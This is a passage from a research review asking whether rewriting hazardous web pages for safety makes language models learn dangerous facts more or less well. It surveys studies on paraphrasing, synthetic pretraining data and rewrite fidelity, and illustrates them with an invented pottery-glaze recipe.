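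Many facts survive a change of wording. If an opinion says that the court "affirmed the judgment", a model that remembers the court upholding the decision knows what happened. But "940 degrees" has no synonym. If a rewriter changes it to "a very high temperature", the model may get better at explaining how the glaze works but worse at explaining how to fire it. Rewriting into another genre could therefore reduce the danger when a hazard depends on an exact value, because the loss of fidelity f could outweigh the gain in learning q.

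It is hard to tell from the experiment how far this applies to numbers. The question-writing instructions for the computer science papers excluded any answer with special characters or mathematical notation, so most of the lost phrases were probably ordinary words. Rewriting might preserve numbers better than phrases, as it did the dates in the Mars passage. The absolute probabilities were also tiny. A log probability of −10 is about 1 in 22,000, so the model would seldom have produced the exact words under either condition.

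The loss also disappeared when the source stayed in the training data. Training on the source, paraphrases and auxiliary views together gave a factual log probability of −9.56, the best of the four conditions, although the model trained on the source less often than in the first two. The exception was the medical case reports, arguably the closest of the three domains to hazardous technical material, where even the mixture did worse on the factual completions.

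Yandex found a similar benefit from keeping the originals. In short continued-pretraining runs, its researchers used encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to an internal test. Training on repeated copies of the pages gave a score of 59.5%. Training on rewrites alone raised that score by 2.3 points, and combining the repeated pages with rewrites raised it by 4.6. Adding question-and-answer pairs to that combination brought the gain to 6.9 points, although the pairs by themselves added only 0.1. Yandex kept the source pages the same across runs, which is a weaker control than matching the number of training tokens. Still, both sets of results suggest that a model will learn a harmful page's contents more thoroughly if a developer adds rewrites and keeps the original than if the developer replaces the page with its rewrite.

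### Small and large batches

Varied biographies greatly helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models, but Chang and colleagues saw no lasting gain from paraphrases. Lee and colleagues think batch size explains the difference, and tested this on six of their documents with batches of up to 256 sequences.

When trained in small batches on repeated copies of the source, the model improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse on the inference items. This is overfitting, in which the model adapts so closely to the exact text that it can no longer use its content in other settings. With nine paraphrases, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. The decline shrank as the batches grew, and at 256 sequences, training on the repeated source worked nearly as well as training on the paraphrases. The researchers suggest that a larger batch contains more unrelated text, so each update moves the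 model less towards the repeated document. If so, paraphrases and large batches would prevent the same problem, and using either would make the other unnecessary.

Results differed for factual items. Paraphrases helped in small batches, at least for models with 7 billion or more parameters, while larger batches barely improved results from repeating the source. At 256 sequences per batch, paraphrases did slightly worse than repetition in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra unrelated text diluted what the model could learn from the paraphrases. The idea that paraphrasing prevents overfitting therefore fits the inference results better than the factual ones, which are the relevant results for details such as a temperature or a dose.

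The two earlier studies fall at opposite ends of this range. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, about 49,000 tokens in total, and paraphrasing helped. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 4.2 million in total, and found that paraphrasing gave smaller immediate gains. The run in the table above used batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the same total as Chang and colleagues, and paraphrases again did slightly worse than repetition on factual log probability.

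Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *KItCAT*. They continue a model's pretraining on niche documents such as manuals, replacing a random subset of the input tokens with other tokens but still training the model to predict the original text. They report that this reduces the need for paraphrases. Random corruption adds no new explanation or better wording, so if it can substitute for paraphrasing, part of the benefit of paraphrasing must come from stopping the model from relying on one exact sequence of tokens.

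However, the batch-size explanation does not fully account for the older experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained no unrelated text, so enlarging them would only have added more biographies, and the proposed dilution could not have happened in the same way. Their models failed because of where they had stored the facts, and their performance did not improve and then collapse. Chang and colleagues showed each passage only ten times, 100 steps apart, which may be too few exposures to cause overfitting. That might also explain why paraphrasing didn't slow forgetting in their batches of 128, where one would otherwise expect it to help more than in the large ones.

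In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), larger batches increased verbatim memorization in models with 1 billion parameters, most of all for sequences that the model had seen more than 32 times. Large batches evidently don't prevent every effect of repetition. They may help a model recite a text more accurately while also protecting its ability to use the content elsewhere, but neither paper tests both effects together.

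If the explanation is right, the share of each batch that concerns a fact probably matters more than the number of sequences. In large-scale pretraining, a hazardous page makes up only a few thousand of the millions of tokens in a batch, and the rest of the batch already limits overfitting. Simply rewording the page should then help the model learn little more than repeating it would.

### Model size and the strength of the rewriter

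The auxiliary views did little for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and paraphrases slightly hurt its performance. The benefit appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew at 13 billion and 32 billion. A developer who checks a rewritten corpus by training a small model on it could therefore find no added hazardous knowledge, while the full-sized model could still acquire it.

Lee and colleagues repeated the main comparison on five other open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised factual multiple-choice accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points and inference accuracy by 0.3 to 5.9 points. The factual log probability also improved in four of the five models. The benefit also grew with size when they used human-written explanations from the web, but they had these for only two documents and call the result suggestive.

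Lee and colleagues also compared the models' parameters before and after training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, paraphrases moved the parameters furthest, and adding auxiliary views reduced the movement while improving the scores. The auxiliary views also shifted the changes towards the middle and final layers, a pattern missing from the smallest model. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models store the knowledge in a more general form, but the distance that parameters move is weak evidence of what they store.

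The strength of the rewriter mattered much less than the size of the model trained on its output. Lee and colleagues regenerated the auxiliary views with eleven generator configurations (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) and trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on each set. OLMo-2's best factual accuracy ranged only from 0.385 to 0.405 across these sets, compared with 0.377 for the paraphrases. The open model gpt-oss-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, did worst of the generators on the factual questions, but training on its views gave the highest accuracy. The correlation between a generator's own accuracy and the trained model's accuracy was −0.18, which with ten data points is indistinguishable from zero. The amount of text a generator wrote was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.68.

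This makes sense if, as Allen-Zhu and Li argued, a rewriter doesn't need to know the facts already. If so, a rewriter that is cheap to run could make a hazardous fact easier to learn.

Yandex, by contrast, found that results on medical articles depended on which model did the rewriting, though models trained on rewritten articles scored substantially higher than models trained on the originals. Medical articles may be harder to restate than case reports and court opinions, or the rewriters may have differed in how much of the originals they kept. Lee and colleagues doubt that their result extends to highly specialized fields in which the generator has difficulty interpreting the source. Much hazardous technical material presumably belongs to such fields. They also didn't instruct any generator to make the material safer, so their experiment can't show whether a stronger model would be better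 at removing a dangerous detail while keeping the rest.

### Background knowledge

Safety rewriting adds context, some of which may be what a model needs to understand the dangerous part. Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of background. Prerequisite material was textbook chapters on the foundations of each document, generated with instructions to leave out the document's own new ideas. Contextual material was the papers or court opinions that the document cited. This comparison covered only computer science and law because medical case reports have no comparable set of citations.

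The models lacked some of the prerequisite knowledge. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% on questions about prerequisite topics before training on the textbook chapters and 54.5% afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 68.6% to 72.7%.

Background also helped the models learn the documents themselves. The figures below are the largest improvements in log probability during training:

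| Training text | Factual items | Inference items |
|---|---|---|
| Source and nine paraphrases | 4.23 | 2.03 |
| The same, plus prerequisite chapters | 6.68 | 3.97 |
| The same, plus cited works | 6.87 | 3.88 |
| Source and nine paraphrases, repeated to match the added tokens | 7.35 | 3.95 |

Adding background was much better than adding nothing, but spending the same tokens on more copies of the document and its paraphrases (last row) was about as good for inference and better for factual recall. The better choice varied by domain. For the court opinions, prerequisite chapters gave an inference gain of 2.33, against 2.05 for the extra copies, while for the computer science papers the extra copies did slightly better. Whether the chapters came at the beginning, middle or end of training made little difference.

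A rewrite that explains why a process works could therefore help a model learn technical details from other pages, even if the rewrite contains none of them. A warning that the process is dangerous is a different kind of context, and these results provide no evidence that it would have the same effect. The benefit should also be smaller in large models, which have already learned most of the foundations. The gap was 10.7 points in the smaller model and 4.1 in the larger one.

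### Forgetting after the last exposure

The run closest to real pretraining lasted 100 steps, with new documents at every step. If it used the same 41 million tokens of new documents as the main experiments, they made up about a tenth of its training data. A hazardous web page makes up a far smaller share of real pretraining data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a short run from a late version of a model is no substitute for pretraining from scratch, and that results from three domains and models of at most 32 billion parameters may not hold for other domains and models.

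They also took their final scores at the last training step, when the model had only recently seen the documents. This timing matters because Chang and colleagues found that the early lead of repeated passages disappeared within about 1,000 steps of the last exposure. The advantage of auxiliary views might fade too. It might also grow, because Chang and colleagues found that abilities that depend on combining several facts built up slowly and usually faded slowly.

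Neither study had its models answer questions in their own words. Log probabilities and multiple-choice scores show that a model favours the right answer more than it did before, but not that a person could get the answer out of it. A more direct test would continue ordinary pretraining for several thousand steps after the model last saw the new documents, then ask it open questions whose answers are exact values.

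## Evidence from rewriting web text at scale

Most developers who rewrite web text do it to make models more capable, not safer. Good text is scarce, and a model trained repeatedly on the same pages learns less each time and eventually overfits. Rewriting the pages gives it fresh text on the same subjects. Developers now do this with trillions of tokens and very large models, so the setting is much more realistic than in the experiments above. However, their tests seldom measure recall of facts separately from other abilities.

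*Rephrasing the Web* (2024), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, introduced WRAP, a method in which a language model rewrites web pages in several styles. The method improved the pretraining of models with about 1.3 billion parameters. A replication, *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), was less encouraging. Models trained only on rewrites scored 1.8 to 5.5 percentage points lower on benchmarks than a model trained on the original pages, though mixing rewrites and originals in equal parts raised scores by up to 1.7 points.

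Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a related method to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents. A language model picked out the people and things in each article and wrote new texts about how they were related, expanding 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Pretraining projects have since generated far more text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project rephrased two trillion tokens, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pretraining data.

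### What rewriting does to a noisy page

A real web page on Marrowby glaze might look like this:

> MENU | CART (0) | FREE SHIPPING!!! Re: Re: grey bowls?? same here lol, went up to 940 and now they come out blue. SIGN UP FOR OUR NEWSLETTER. you have to leave it six hours tho. this is for marrowby btw

This page contains the whole recipe, but a model trained on it would have trouble associating the recipe with the glaze's name. The word "marrowby" comes after "940", so the model can't use the name to predict the number. Rewriting the page as "Marrowby glaze turns blue after six hours at 940 degrees" removes the clutter and puts the name before the numbers.

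In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared twelve rewriting instructions. For each, they pretrained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The pages came from FineWeb-HQ, the part of a large web dataset that a classifier had rated most educational. A small open model, Gemma 3 1B, did the rewriting. The table gives the average scores on all benchmarks and on the two general-knowledge tests for nine of the instructions.

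| Instruction | What the rewriter should do with the facts | All benchmarks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pages) | – | 11.82 | 14.7 |
| Extract knowledge | Restate useful facts as textbook prose and drop everything else | 11.81 | 15.1 |
| Knowledge list | List facts, details and numbers | 13.11 | 17.0 |
| Distill | Condense the page but keep values, technical terms and reasoning | 13.17 | 16.9 |
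| Guided rewrite | Treat the page as a draft and write an expert's improved version | 13.72 | 16.5 |
| Continue | Write more text in the same style | 13.73 | 17.2 |
| Tutorial | Turn the essential information into clear steps | 14.30 | 17.7 |
| Question-answer pairs | Ask and answer up to eight questions about the page | 14.58 | 17.6 |
| Table | Put the main data in a table and add one question | 14.83 | 18.7 |
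| Math problem | Turn the page's numbers into a word problem with a solution | 15.31 | 17.6 |

Among the eight instructions taken from earlier work, rewriting pages as question-answer pairs did best, scoring 2.8 points above the original pages. It also beat DCLM, the best unrewritten dataset in the study, which scored 13.77. Extracting knowledge gave no overall improvement. Scores varied by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs with different random seeds, so the gap between distilling and listing is too small to interpret.

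The scores in the table don't show how well each instruction transfers a page's facts to the model. Continuation scored higher overall than distillation, even though a continuation needn't repeat anything on the page and distillation has to preserve important values. Math problems scored highest of all, although a math problem can keep the number 940 and leave out the glaze.

Part of the explanation is that some benchmarks don't test recall. SQuAD v2 is a reading test that supplies the passage with the question, and it makes up a twelfth of the overall score. With question-answer pairs, the SQuAD result rose from 34.5 to 51.7, which by itself accounts for

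(51.7 − 34.5) / 12 ≈ 1.4

of the 2.8-point gain. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing better training data with text that merely resembles the benchmark's format. The general-knowledge scores are more relevant, because the model has to know the answer, but continuation did about as well as distillation there too.

Accuracy in the rewrites seems to matter little for these scores. SmolLM2, another small rewriter, produced the best training data of the six model families tested, although only 68% of its sampled math problems had complete solutions. All of Qwen 3's sampled problems had complete solutions, but many began with identical text. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than strict adherence to the format. Accuracy would matter more for a hazardous fact, because varied rewrites don't help if they get the fact wrong.

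Rewriting with the tutorial instruction raised scores about three times as much for the pages that the classifier had rated most educational as for those it had rated least educational. A model trained only on the least educational pages scored 8.8, and replacing half of the text with rewrites raised this to 9.6. The same change raised the score for the most educational pages from 11.8 to 14.3. Pages with little educational value may contain few facts that the benchmarks test, and rewriting could have a different effect on a badly written page full of technical detail.

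The tutorial format is especially relevant because it suits procedures, which the biography experiments didn't cover. Rewriting a forum thread as a tutorial can put out-of-order steps in sequence, which helps readers and plausibly helps models. But Niklaus and colleagues didn't test whether their models could recall a procedure.

### Kimi K2's test of factual recall

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a more direct test of recall. The Kimi team trained an early version of the model further on wiki text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,300 short factual questions. The model has to state each answer rather than pick it from a list, so the test is close to extraction in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense.

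| Training text | Passes over the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

Every model was trained on ten texts' worth of material, so the amounts of training text were roughly equal if the rewrites were about as long as the originals. A single rewrite produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained. Using ten rewrites instead of one added only 1.6 points, which could be partly chance given the number of questions.

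This is surprising after the biography experiments, in which a single fluent text per person left accuracy at about 10%. But the Kimi model had probably already seen many of the same facts in pretraining, perhaps on the same wiki pages, in which case even one rewrite gave it an additional wording. The team also varied the style and perspective of the rewrites, which makes some of them more like auxiliary views than paraphrases. A third possible explanation is that ten passes over familiar text caused overfitting and lowered the first model's score. The team gives no score from before the extra training, so it's impossible to tell whether rewriting added knowledge or repetition lowered the score.

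Whatever the cause of the difference, the comparison is relevant to the inequality f × q > p from the first section. SimpleQA's questions don't depend on what the rewriter kept, so any facts it dropped count against the rewritten text. The 27.39% therefore reflects both fidelity and learning (f × q), and it exceeds the 23.76% for the original text (p). Some correct answers in both conditions must have come from earlier training, so neither number measures f × q or p exactly. Still, the model seems to have learned more ordinary encyclopedic facts from a single rewrite than from the original text.

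However, the Kimi team designed its rewriter to keep the facts. The team split long documents into segments and rewrote them in order, with the earlier text as context, because a model that rewrites a long document all at once tends to leave things out. The team also compared each rewrite's meaning with that of its source. A safety rewriter might keep far less of a dangerous page. The final model was also trained on less varied text than the best condition in the test, since the team rewrote each collection at most twice.

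### Focusing on one question at a time

Ten rewrites helped the Kimi model only slightly more than one did. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest why adding more rewrites stops helping and how to get around this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic text about 265 fictional stories and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the stories. For comparison, they let the same model, without this training, look up passages from the stories while answering (retrieval-augmented generation).

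Plain rephrasing and three other existing methods all levelled off before they matched retrieval, even with up to 700 million synthetic tokens and a much larger model writing them. Han and colleagues suspect that the rewrites differed in style but kept covering the same parts of each story. For example, if every rewrite of a page focuses on the kiln temperature, even the hundredth version will omit the six hours.

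Their remedy, Focal Rewriting, generates questions about a document and adds one to each rewriting instruction, in the form "Focus on the question". A rewriter told to focus on why bowls come out grey has to write about the firing time. Together, the rewrites then cover more of the document's content.

They combined these texts in equal parts with synthetic questions and explained answers. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, like the curve that Gaber and colleagues fitted to exposures, and did not plateau within the range tested. The mixture reached 67.0% without the focus questions, compared with about 65% for retrieval. Adding the focus questions raised accuracy to about 68% and made the curve steeper.

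The model also learned something more general from the questions, since mixing in questions and answers about unrelated medical records helped it learn from rewrites of the stories. Questions about the stories themselves helped more. Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training had a similar effect with invented people, and here the effect appears in an already pretrained model with ordinary prose.

These results involve far more rewriting than a safety pipeline would normally do. The benefit of focus questions appeared beyond 175 million tokens, about 100 times the length of the original stories, whereas one safety rewrite per page produces about as much text as the original. On the fitted curves, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, needed 102 times the original text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813 times, so larger models evidently need fewer versions. A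 hazardous fact could approach that much rewriting only if it appeared on many pages or the developer rewrote each page many times.

What a safety rewriter focuses on could matter as much as how often it rewrites. If every version explains why kilns burn people, a model would learn a lot about burns and little about the glaze. It would learn mostly about the glaze if the versions instead explained how the glaze works so that readers could understand the danger. This is an inference from Han and colleagues' method, which they did not design to hide information.

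Their main test also has the usual weakness of multiple choice, and some of the synthetic questions may have resembled the test questions. They tried one benchmark with free-form answers, FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about financial documents. Their method beat retrieval there with Llama but not with Qwen3 8B, the only time it failed to beat retrieval in six comparisons across three benchmarks.

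### Rewriting from several documents at once

The methods so far each start from one document, whereas *K2-Horizon* describes rewriting that starts from a question and draws on several documents. Its developers took questions from Quora and a dataset called Natural Questions, and had a language model write five deeper follow-ups to each, for about 6 million in total. For each question, a search engine retrieved the full text of the eight most relevant documents out of 994 million from the training corpus. A 120-billion-parameter model then wrote new texts based on them, each in an assigned genre or style of reasoning, such as a lesson plan, a legal memorandum or a timeline with dependencies. This produced 1.1 billion texts containing 3.18 trillion tokens, an average of nearly 190 texts per question.

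The aim was to gather knowledge scattered across the web. Suppose one page mentions that Marrowby glaze can turn blue, another gives the temperature for "the blue Marrowby effect", and a third, on grey bowls, says that six hours is enough. No page contains the full recipe, and a model trained on all three might store each fact separately and never connect them, particularly if they appear under different names. A rewriter given all three pages can write the recipe in one sentence.

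This concern is separate from the paraphrasing effect. A filter that checks each page separately would correctly pass all three, because none is dangerous alone and the dangerous text exists only after the rewriting. The rewriting could also weaken the reassurance that Li and colleagues draw from the difficulty of combining facts, because the rewriter combines them before training begins. The planning texts, which cover resource budgets, risks and mitigations, do more of this combining than an encyclopedia article would. A developer who uses this method should therefore filter the rewritten texts as well as the sources.

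Combining documents also introduces new errors. A rewriter could take the temperature from a page about another glaze and confidently write a recipe that ruins the bowls. *K2-Horizon* verified little of its synthetic pretraining data, arguing that a text with one wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. That is reasonable for teaching general reasoning, but for teaching a single fact it means that some of the combined recipes will be false, and nobody has measured how many.

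There is also no direct test of how the method affects recall. The developers compared three training mixtures in which texts of this kind made up 12.5%, 16.4% and 19.0% of the tokens, but they also changed the shares of web text, math and instructions.

### Formatting, variety and extra text

In most of this research, it is similarly hard to tell which change raised the score. A question-answer page, for example, differs from the forum thread it was made from in wording, layout, length and clarity, and any of these could explain the improvement. Some comparisons narrow the possibilities. Niklaus and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so extra text can't explain why some instructions worked better than others, though they had to repeat samples when an instruction produced short outputs. The last two rows of the Kimi table come closest to isolating the effect of variety,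 which accounted for the smaller part of the gain. Han and colleagues increased the amount of text and the number of versions together, so their curve doesn't show how much each contributed.

Rewriting also uses computing power that a developer could have used for more training. *RePro* (2025) describes a comparison that accounted for this by giving a model extra passes over the best original pages until the total computation was equal. Rewriting the weaker pages was still the better use of that computation. Rewriting also takes less computation than it used to. The rewriter in *RePro* needed 727 GPU-hours to process 72 billion tokens, while an earlier method needed 63,360.

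Even a perfectly controlled run may not measure whether a model has learned specific facts. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares repeating a limited corpus with paraphrasing it, but its main measure is validation loss, or how well the model predicts web pages it hasn't seen. A lower loss might come from better grammar or a better sense of how recipes usually go, so it wouldn't show whether the model knows that a particular recipe needs 940 degrees.

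Results from small models may not hold for large ones either. The mixture that did best in 1.5-billion-parameter runs for *K2-Horizon* was predicted to do worst at 31 billion, so its developers chose another. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriter size had a similar effect in trained models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, but they compared the rewriting instructions only at 1.2 billion.

None of these projects measured how well models learn hazardous facts, although some may well have rewritten such facts. Niklaus and colleagues used their best formats to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens written as tutorials, tables, FAQs and math problems, without filtering for or against any topic. If the source data included a page with a dangerous procedure, the rewriter may have turned it into a tutorial with no warnings. For a developer who already rewrites web text to improve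 capability, the alternative to a safety rewrite may be that tutorial rather than the original page.

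## Measuring which facts survive a language model's rewrite

A rewrite can make a hazardous fact easier to learn only if it still contains the fact. The training experiments largely avoided losing facts. Allen-Zhu and Li filled in templates, which can't lose a fact, and the Kimi team designed its rewriter to preserve facts. A safety rewriter has instructions to change the text, so its fidelity f could be much lower.

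### What counts as the same fact

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, give a useful definition. They split a sentence into the words y that name the answer and the remaining words x. In "The capital of the United States is Washington D.C.", y is "Washington D.C.", and the sentence carries the fact (United States, capital, Washington D.C.). A sentence about the country's "designated capital city" that ends in the same y carries the same fact, so the two are knowledge equivalent. They don't have to mean the same thing overall. Compare:

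> Fire Marrowby glaze at 940 degrees.

> No beginner should fire Marrowby glaze, because it needs 940 degrees and a kiln that hot can cause terrible burns.

A reader learns the temperature from both sentences, although one is an instruction and the other a warning. "Fire Marrowby glaze at 490 degrees" is much closer to the first sentence in wording and general meaning, but it gives the wrong temperature.

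For this reason, overall similarity is a poor measure of whether a rewrite preserves the facts. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Another model scored how close each rewrite was in meaning to its original. Pairs of unrelated abstracts averaged 0.11. Every version averaged about 0.90 or higher, but one failed to reproduce more than a third of the numbers.

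Kang and colleagues keep y word for word in their paraphrases. An audit can be slightly less strict, accepting "nine hundred and forty" for "940" but not "very hot". Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* that some terms have no acceptable substitute. They doubt that a language model can reliably paraphrase without altering facts, so they vary only the formatting, for example by putting a document in quotation marks. This preserves every fact but can't soften the tone or add a warning.

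### Auditing a rewrite

Suppose a web page gives this invented recipe:

> Marrowby glaze is 60 grams of ash, 40 grams of feldspar and 90 millilitres of water. Sieve the ash before you mix it in, because lumps leave brown spots. Brush on two coats, then fire at 940 degrees. Give it six hours or the blue won't have time to develop.

A safety rewriter returns:

> Potters wear masks when they mix Marrowby glaze because ash and feldspar dust can irritate the lungs. They mix roughly equal parts of the two powders with water, and they sieve the ash because lumps leave brown spots. Once a few coats are on, an experienced potter fires the piece at 490 degrees for six hours, which gives the blue time to develop.

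The auditor first splits the source into atomic facts, each of which can be right or wrong independently of the others. Each fact should name its subject ("Marrowby glaze needs 940 degrees", not "fire at 940"), because a rewrite that keeps the number but drops the name loses the connection between them. This recipe has 15 facts. Four are names (the glaze and its three ingredients), six are quantities, three concern the order of steps (sieving before mixing, mixing before brushing, brushing before firing) and two are reasons.

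The auditor then checks the rewrite for each fact and marks the fact as kept, blurred, wrong or missing. A blurred fact appears only in a vaguer form, such as "a few coats" instead of "two coats".

| Kind of fact | In the source | Kept | Blurred | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantities | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Order of steps | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reasons | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
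| Total | 15 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The fidelity is 9/15, or 60%. A potter with only this rewrite would know what goes into the glaze and why each step matters, but couldn't make the glaze. A rewrite that kept all the names and quantities but dropped the order and the reasons would score 10/15, or 67%, and an experienced potter could probably follow it. The separate counts for each kind of fact are therefore more informative than the total.

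The auditor also lists what the rewriter added, in this case that the dust can irritate the lungs and that potters wear masks. Neither claim appears on the original page, so someone has to check them against another source.

With millions of pages, a language model has to do most of this work, and people should check a sample of its judgements. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, used a small Llama model to split texts into atomic claims and compare them. Three of the researchers then judged 580 claims without seeing the model's answers. They agreed closely with one another, and their judgements correlated with the model's at more than 0.9.

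*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports a narrower check, in which a language model audited 501 pairs of original and rewritten medical documents. The researchers read every pair the model flagged for invented facts and found that most of the flags were correct. Reading only flagged pairs reveals false alarms but not the errors the model missed, so a hand-checked sample should include unflagged pairs too.

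### Numbers and names in ordinary rewrites

In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, language models condensed each abstract into bullet points, then expanded the points into a new abstract of at most 250 words for a general reader. The average share of an abstract's numbers that reappeared in the new version ranged from 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90.4% for Muse-Glimmer, both open models from Meta.

These averages are too flattering, because an abstract with no numbers counted as having kept all of them, and 32.3% of the abstracts had none. Among abstracts that did contain numbers, the lowest average was about

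(0.748 − 0.323) / 0.677 ≈ 0.63

and the highest about 0.86. The median was 100% for every version, but for the same reason this means only that at least a quarter or so of the abstracts with numbers kept every one.

The figures apply only partly to safety rewriting. The count required an exact match, so "0.37" rewritten as "37%" counted as a loss, while a number attached to the wrong thing counted as kept. Many numbers in an abstract are sample sizes or percentages that a writer can leave out for a general reader without losing the main point, whereas the numbers in a recipe are often essential. The models also had no instructions to keep or remove numbers.

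Rewrites can lose names at an even higher rate. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes rewrites that cut articles from 231 words to 139 on average and kept only 52% of the named people, places and organisations. The researchers read ten of the rewrites and judged that nine had kept the key facts well enough for their experiment. Ten is a tiny sample, and checking for key facts is less strict than checking every detail. Still, a rewriter can evidently drop many details and keep the ones a reader would consider central. If a hazardous fact is the main point of a page, it may be more likely to survive than the average share of facts kept would suggest.

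### Errors in simplified medical text

Simplifying a medical report for a patient is similar to safety rewriting because the rewriter changes the tone and adds explanations but should keep the facts. In *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. The pooled error rate across 13 of the studies was 7.2%, counting inaccurate, missing or invented information as errors. Two studies counted clinically significant errors and found them in 0.9% of reports. Clinicians rated the reports 4.53 out of 5 for completeness on average.

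A rewriter that is supposed to keep everything therefore seems to lose very little. The 7.2% is a share of reports, so if each report held 20 facts and each faulty report had one error, only about 0.4% of the facts would be affected. But clinicians rating a whole report may miss a dropped detail that an item-by-item audit would catch. The results also varied greatly between studies.

Current rewriters may be more accurate than the ones tested, since most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the average accuracy rating rose from 4.09 for GPT-3.5 to 4.77 for GPT-4. A safety rewriter may be less accurate, because it is asked to tone down alarming content, which hospitals don't ask for when they have reports rewritten.

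Smaller models can be much less reliable. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for four models that summarized reports on operations to remove blood clots from stroke patients. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the blood vessel was on, and 31% concerned which vessel the surgeons had reopened. These details have plausible alternatives that would fit the same sentence, as 490 fits where 940 should be. Technical procedures contain many such details. But summarizing forces a model to leave things out and recombine the rest, so rewriting at full length might cause fewer errors.

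*Where Does the Signal Live?* compares rewriters in a setting closer to safety rewriting, because the output was meant for pretraining. The researchers tested 19 configurations on French medical web pages. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 5, first on whether the rewriter avoided inventing facts and second on whether it kept the medical content. Turning on reasoning in one Qwen model raised the first score from 4.44 to 4.69 but lowered the second from 4.36 to 3.84. The rewrites also shrank from 72% of the source's length to 32%.

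A rewriter can make fewer errors by leaving more out, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee high fidelity. The scores probably make the rewriters look better than they are, since the researchers computed them only on each rewriter's 5,000 outputs with the most medical terms.

### Details that survive attempts to remove them

Privacy researchers study the opposite problem, in which a detail that survives is a failure. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave models invented records, such as medical histories and financial documents, and told them which details to remove or make vaguer. They counted a failure if the detail was still there word for word, if another model could guess it from the rewrite, or if that model's guess was about as close as its guess from the original record.

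GPT-5 successfully handled 90% of the named details, but it handled every detail in only 74% of the records. On a harder set of records, with longer texts and broader instructions ("all information related to locations"), it handled 79% of the details, but every detail in only 16% of the records. In about two-thirds of its failures on the easier set, the detail remained word for word. It also lost about 7% of the details it was supposed to keep.

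Even when the model was explicitly told to remove a detail, the detail survived 10–21% of the time. A safety rewriter has a harder job if it also has to work out which details are dangerous. However, one leaked name can identify a patient, while someone following a hazardous procedure needs all the details at once, not just a temperature. The share of records with any leak would therefore exaggerate the danger of such a procedure.

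Xin and colleagues tested a more general instruction by having GPT-4o remove personal information from patient profiles and then paraphrase the result. An imagined attacker who knew three facts about a patient searched the new profiles for the best match and learned what it could from that profile. The researchers scored privacy from 0, if the attacker could recover everything in the original profile, to 1, if it could recover nothing. The paraphrased profiles scored 0.33, but they looked much safer on a measure based on shared words, where they scored 0.83. A commercial tool that blanks out identifying details scored 0.26, which the researchers describe as leaving 74% of the information available. The three facts alone would have revealed about 20%.

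Each profile came with a medical exam question, which allowed a more practical test. A Llama model answered 69% of the questions correctly with the original profiles, 67% with the paraphrased ones and 44% with no profile. The paraphrasing changed much of the wording but removed very little of what the model needed to answer.

GPT-4o was instructed to remove personal details, such as age and occupation, so these results don't show that it failed to remove technical ones. They are more relevant to a safety rewriter that targets tone and leaves the technical content alone. The privacy score also depends on both how much information survives the rewrite and how well the attacker searches. The attacker found the right paraphrased profile only 70% of the time, which makes the rewriting look safer than it was, and even untouched profiles scored 0.15 instead of 0.

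### Facts and errors that the rewriter adds

A rewriter may also add facts from its own knowledge. *RePro* gives the example of a web page listing five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. Some rewriters added loosely related history, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The assassination is real, so a reader of the rewrite would learn a true fact that wasn't on the page.

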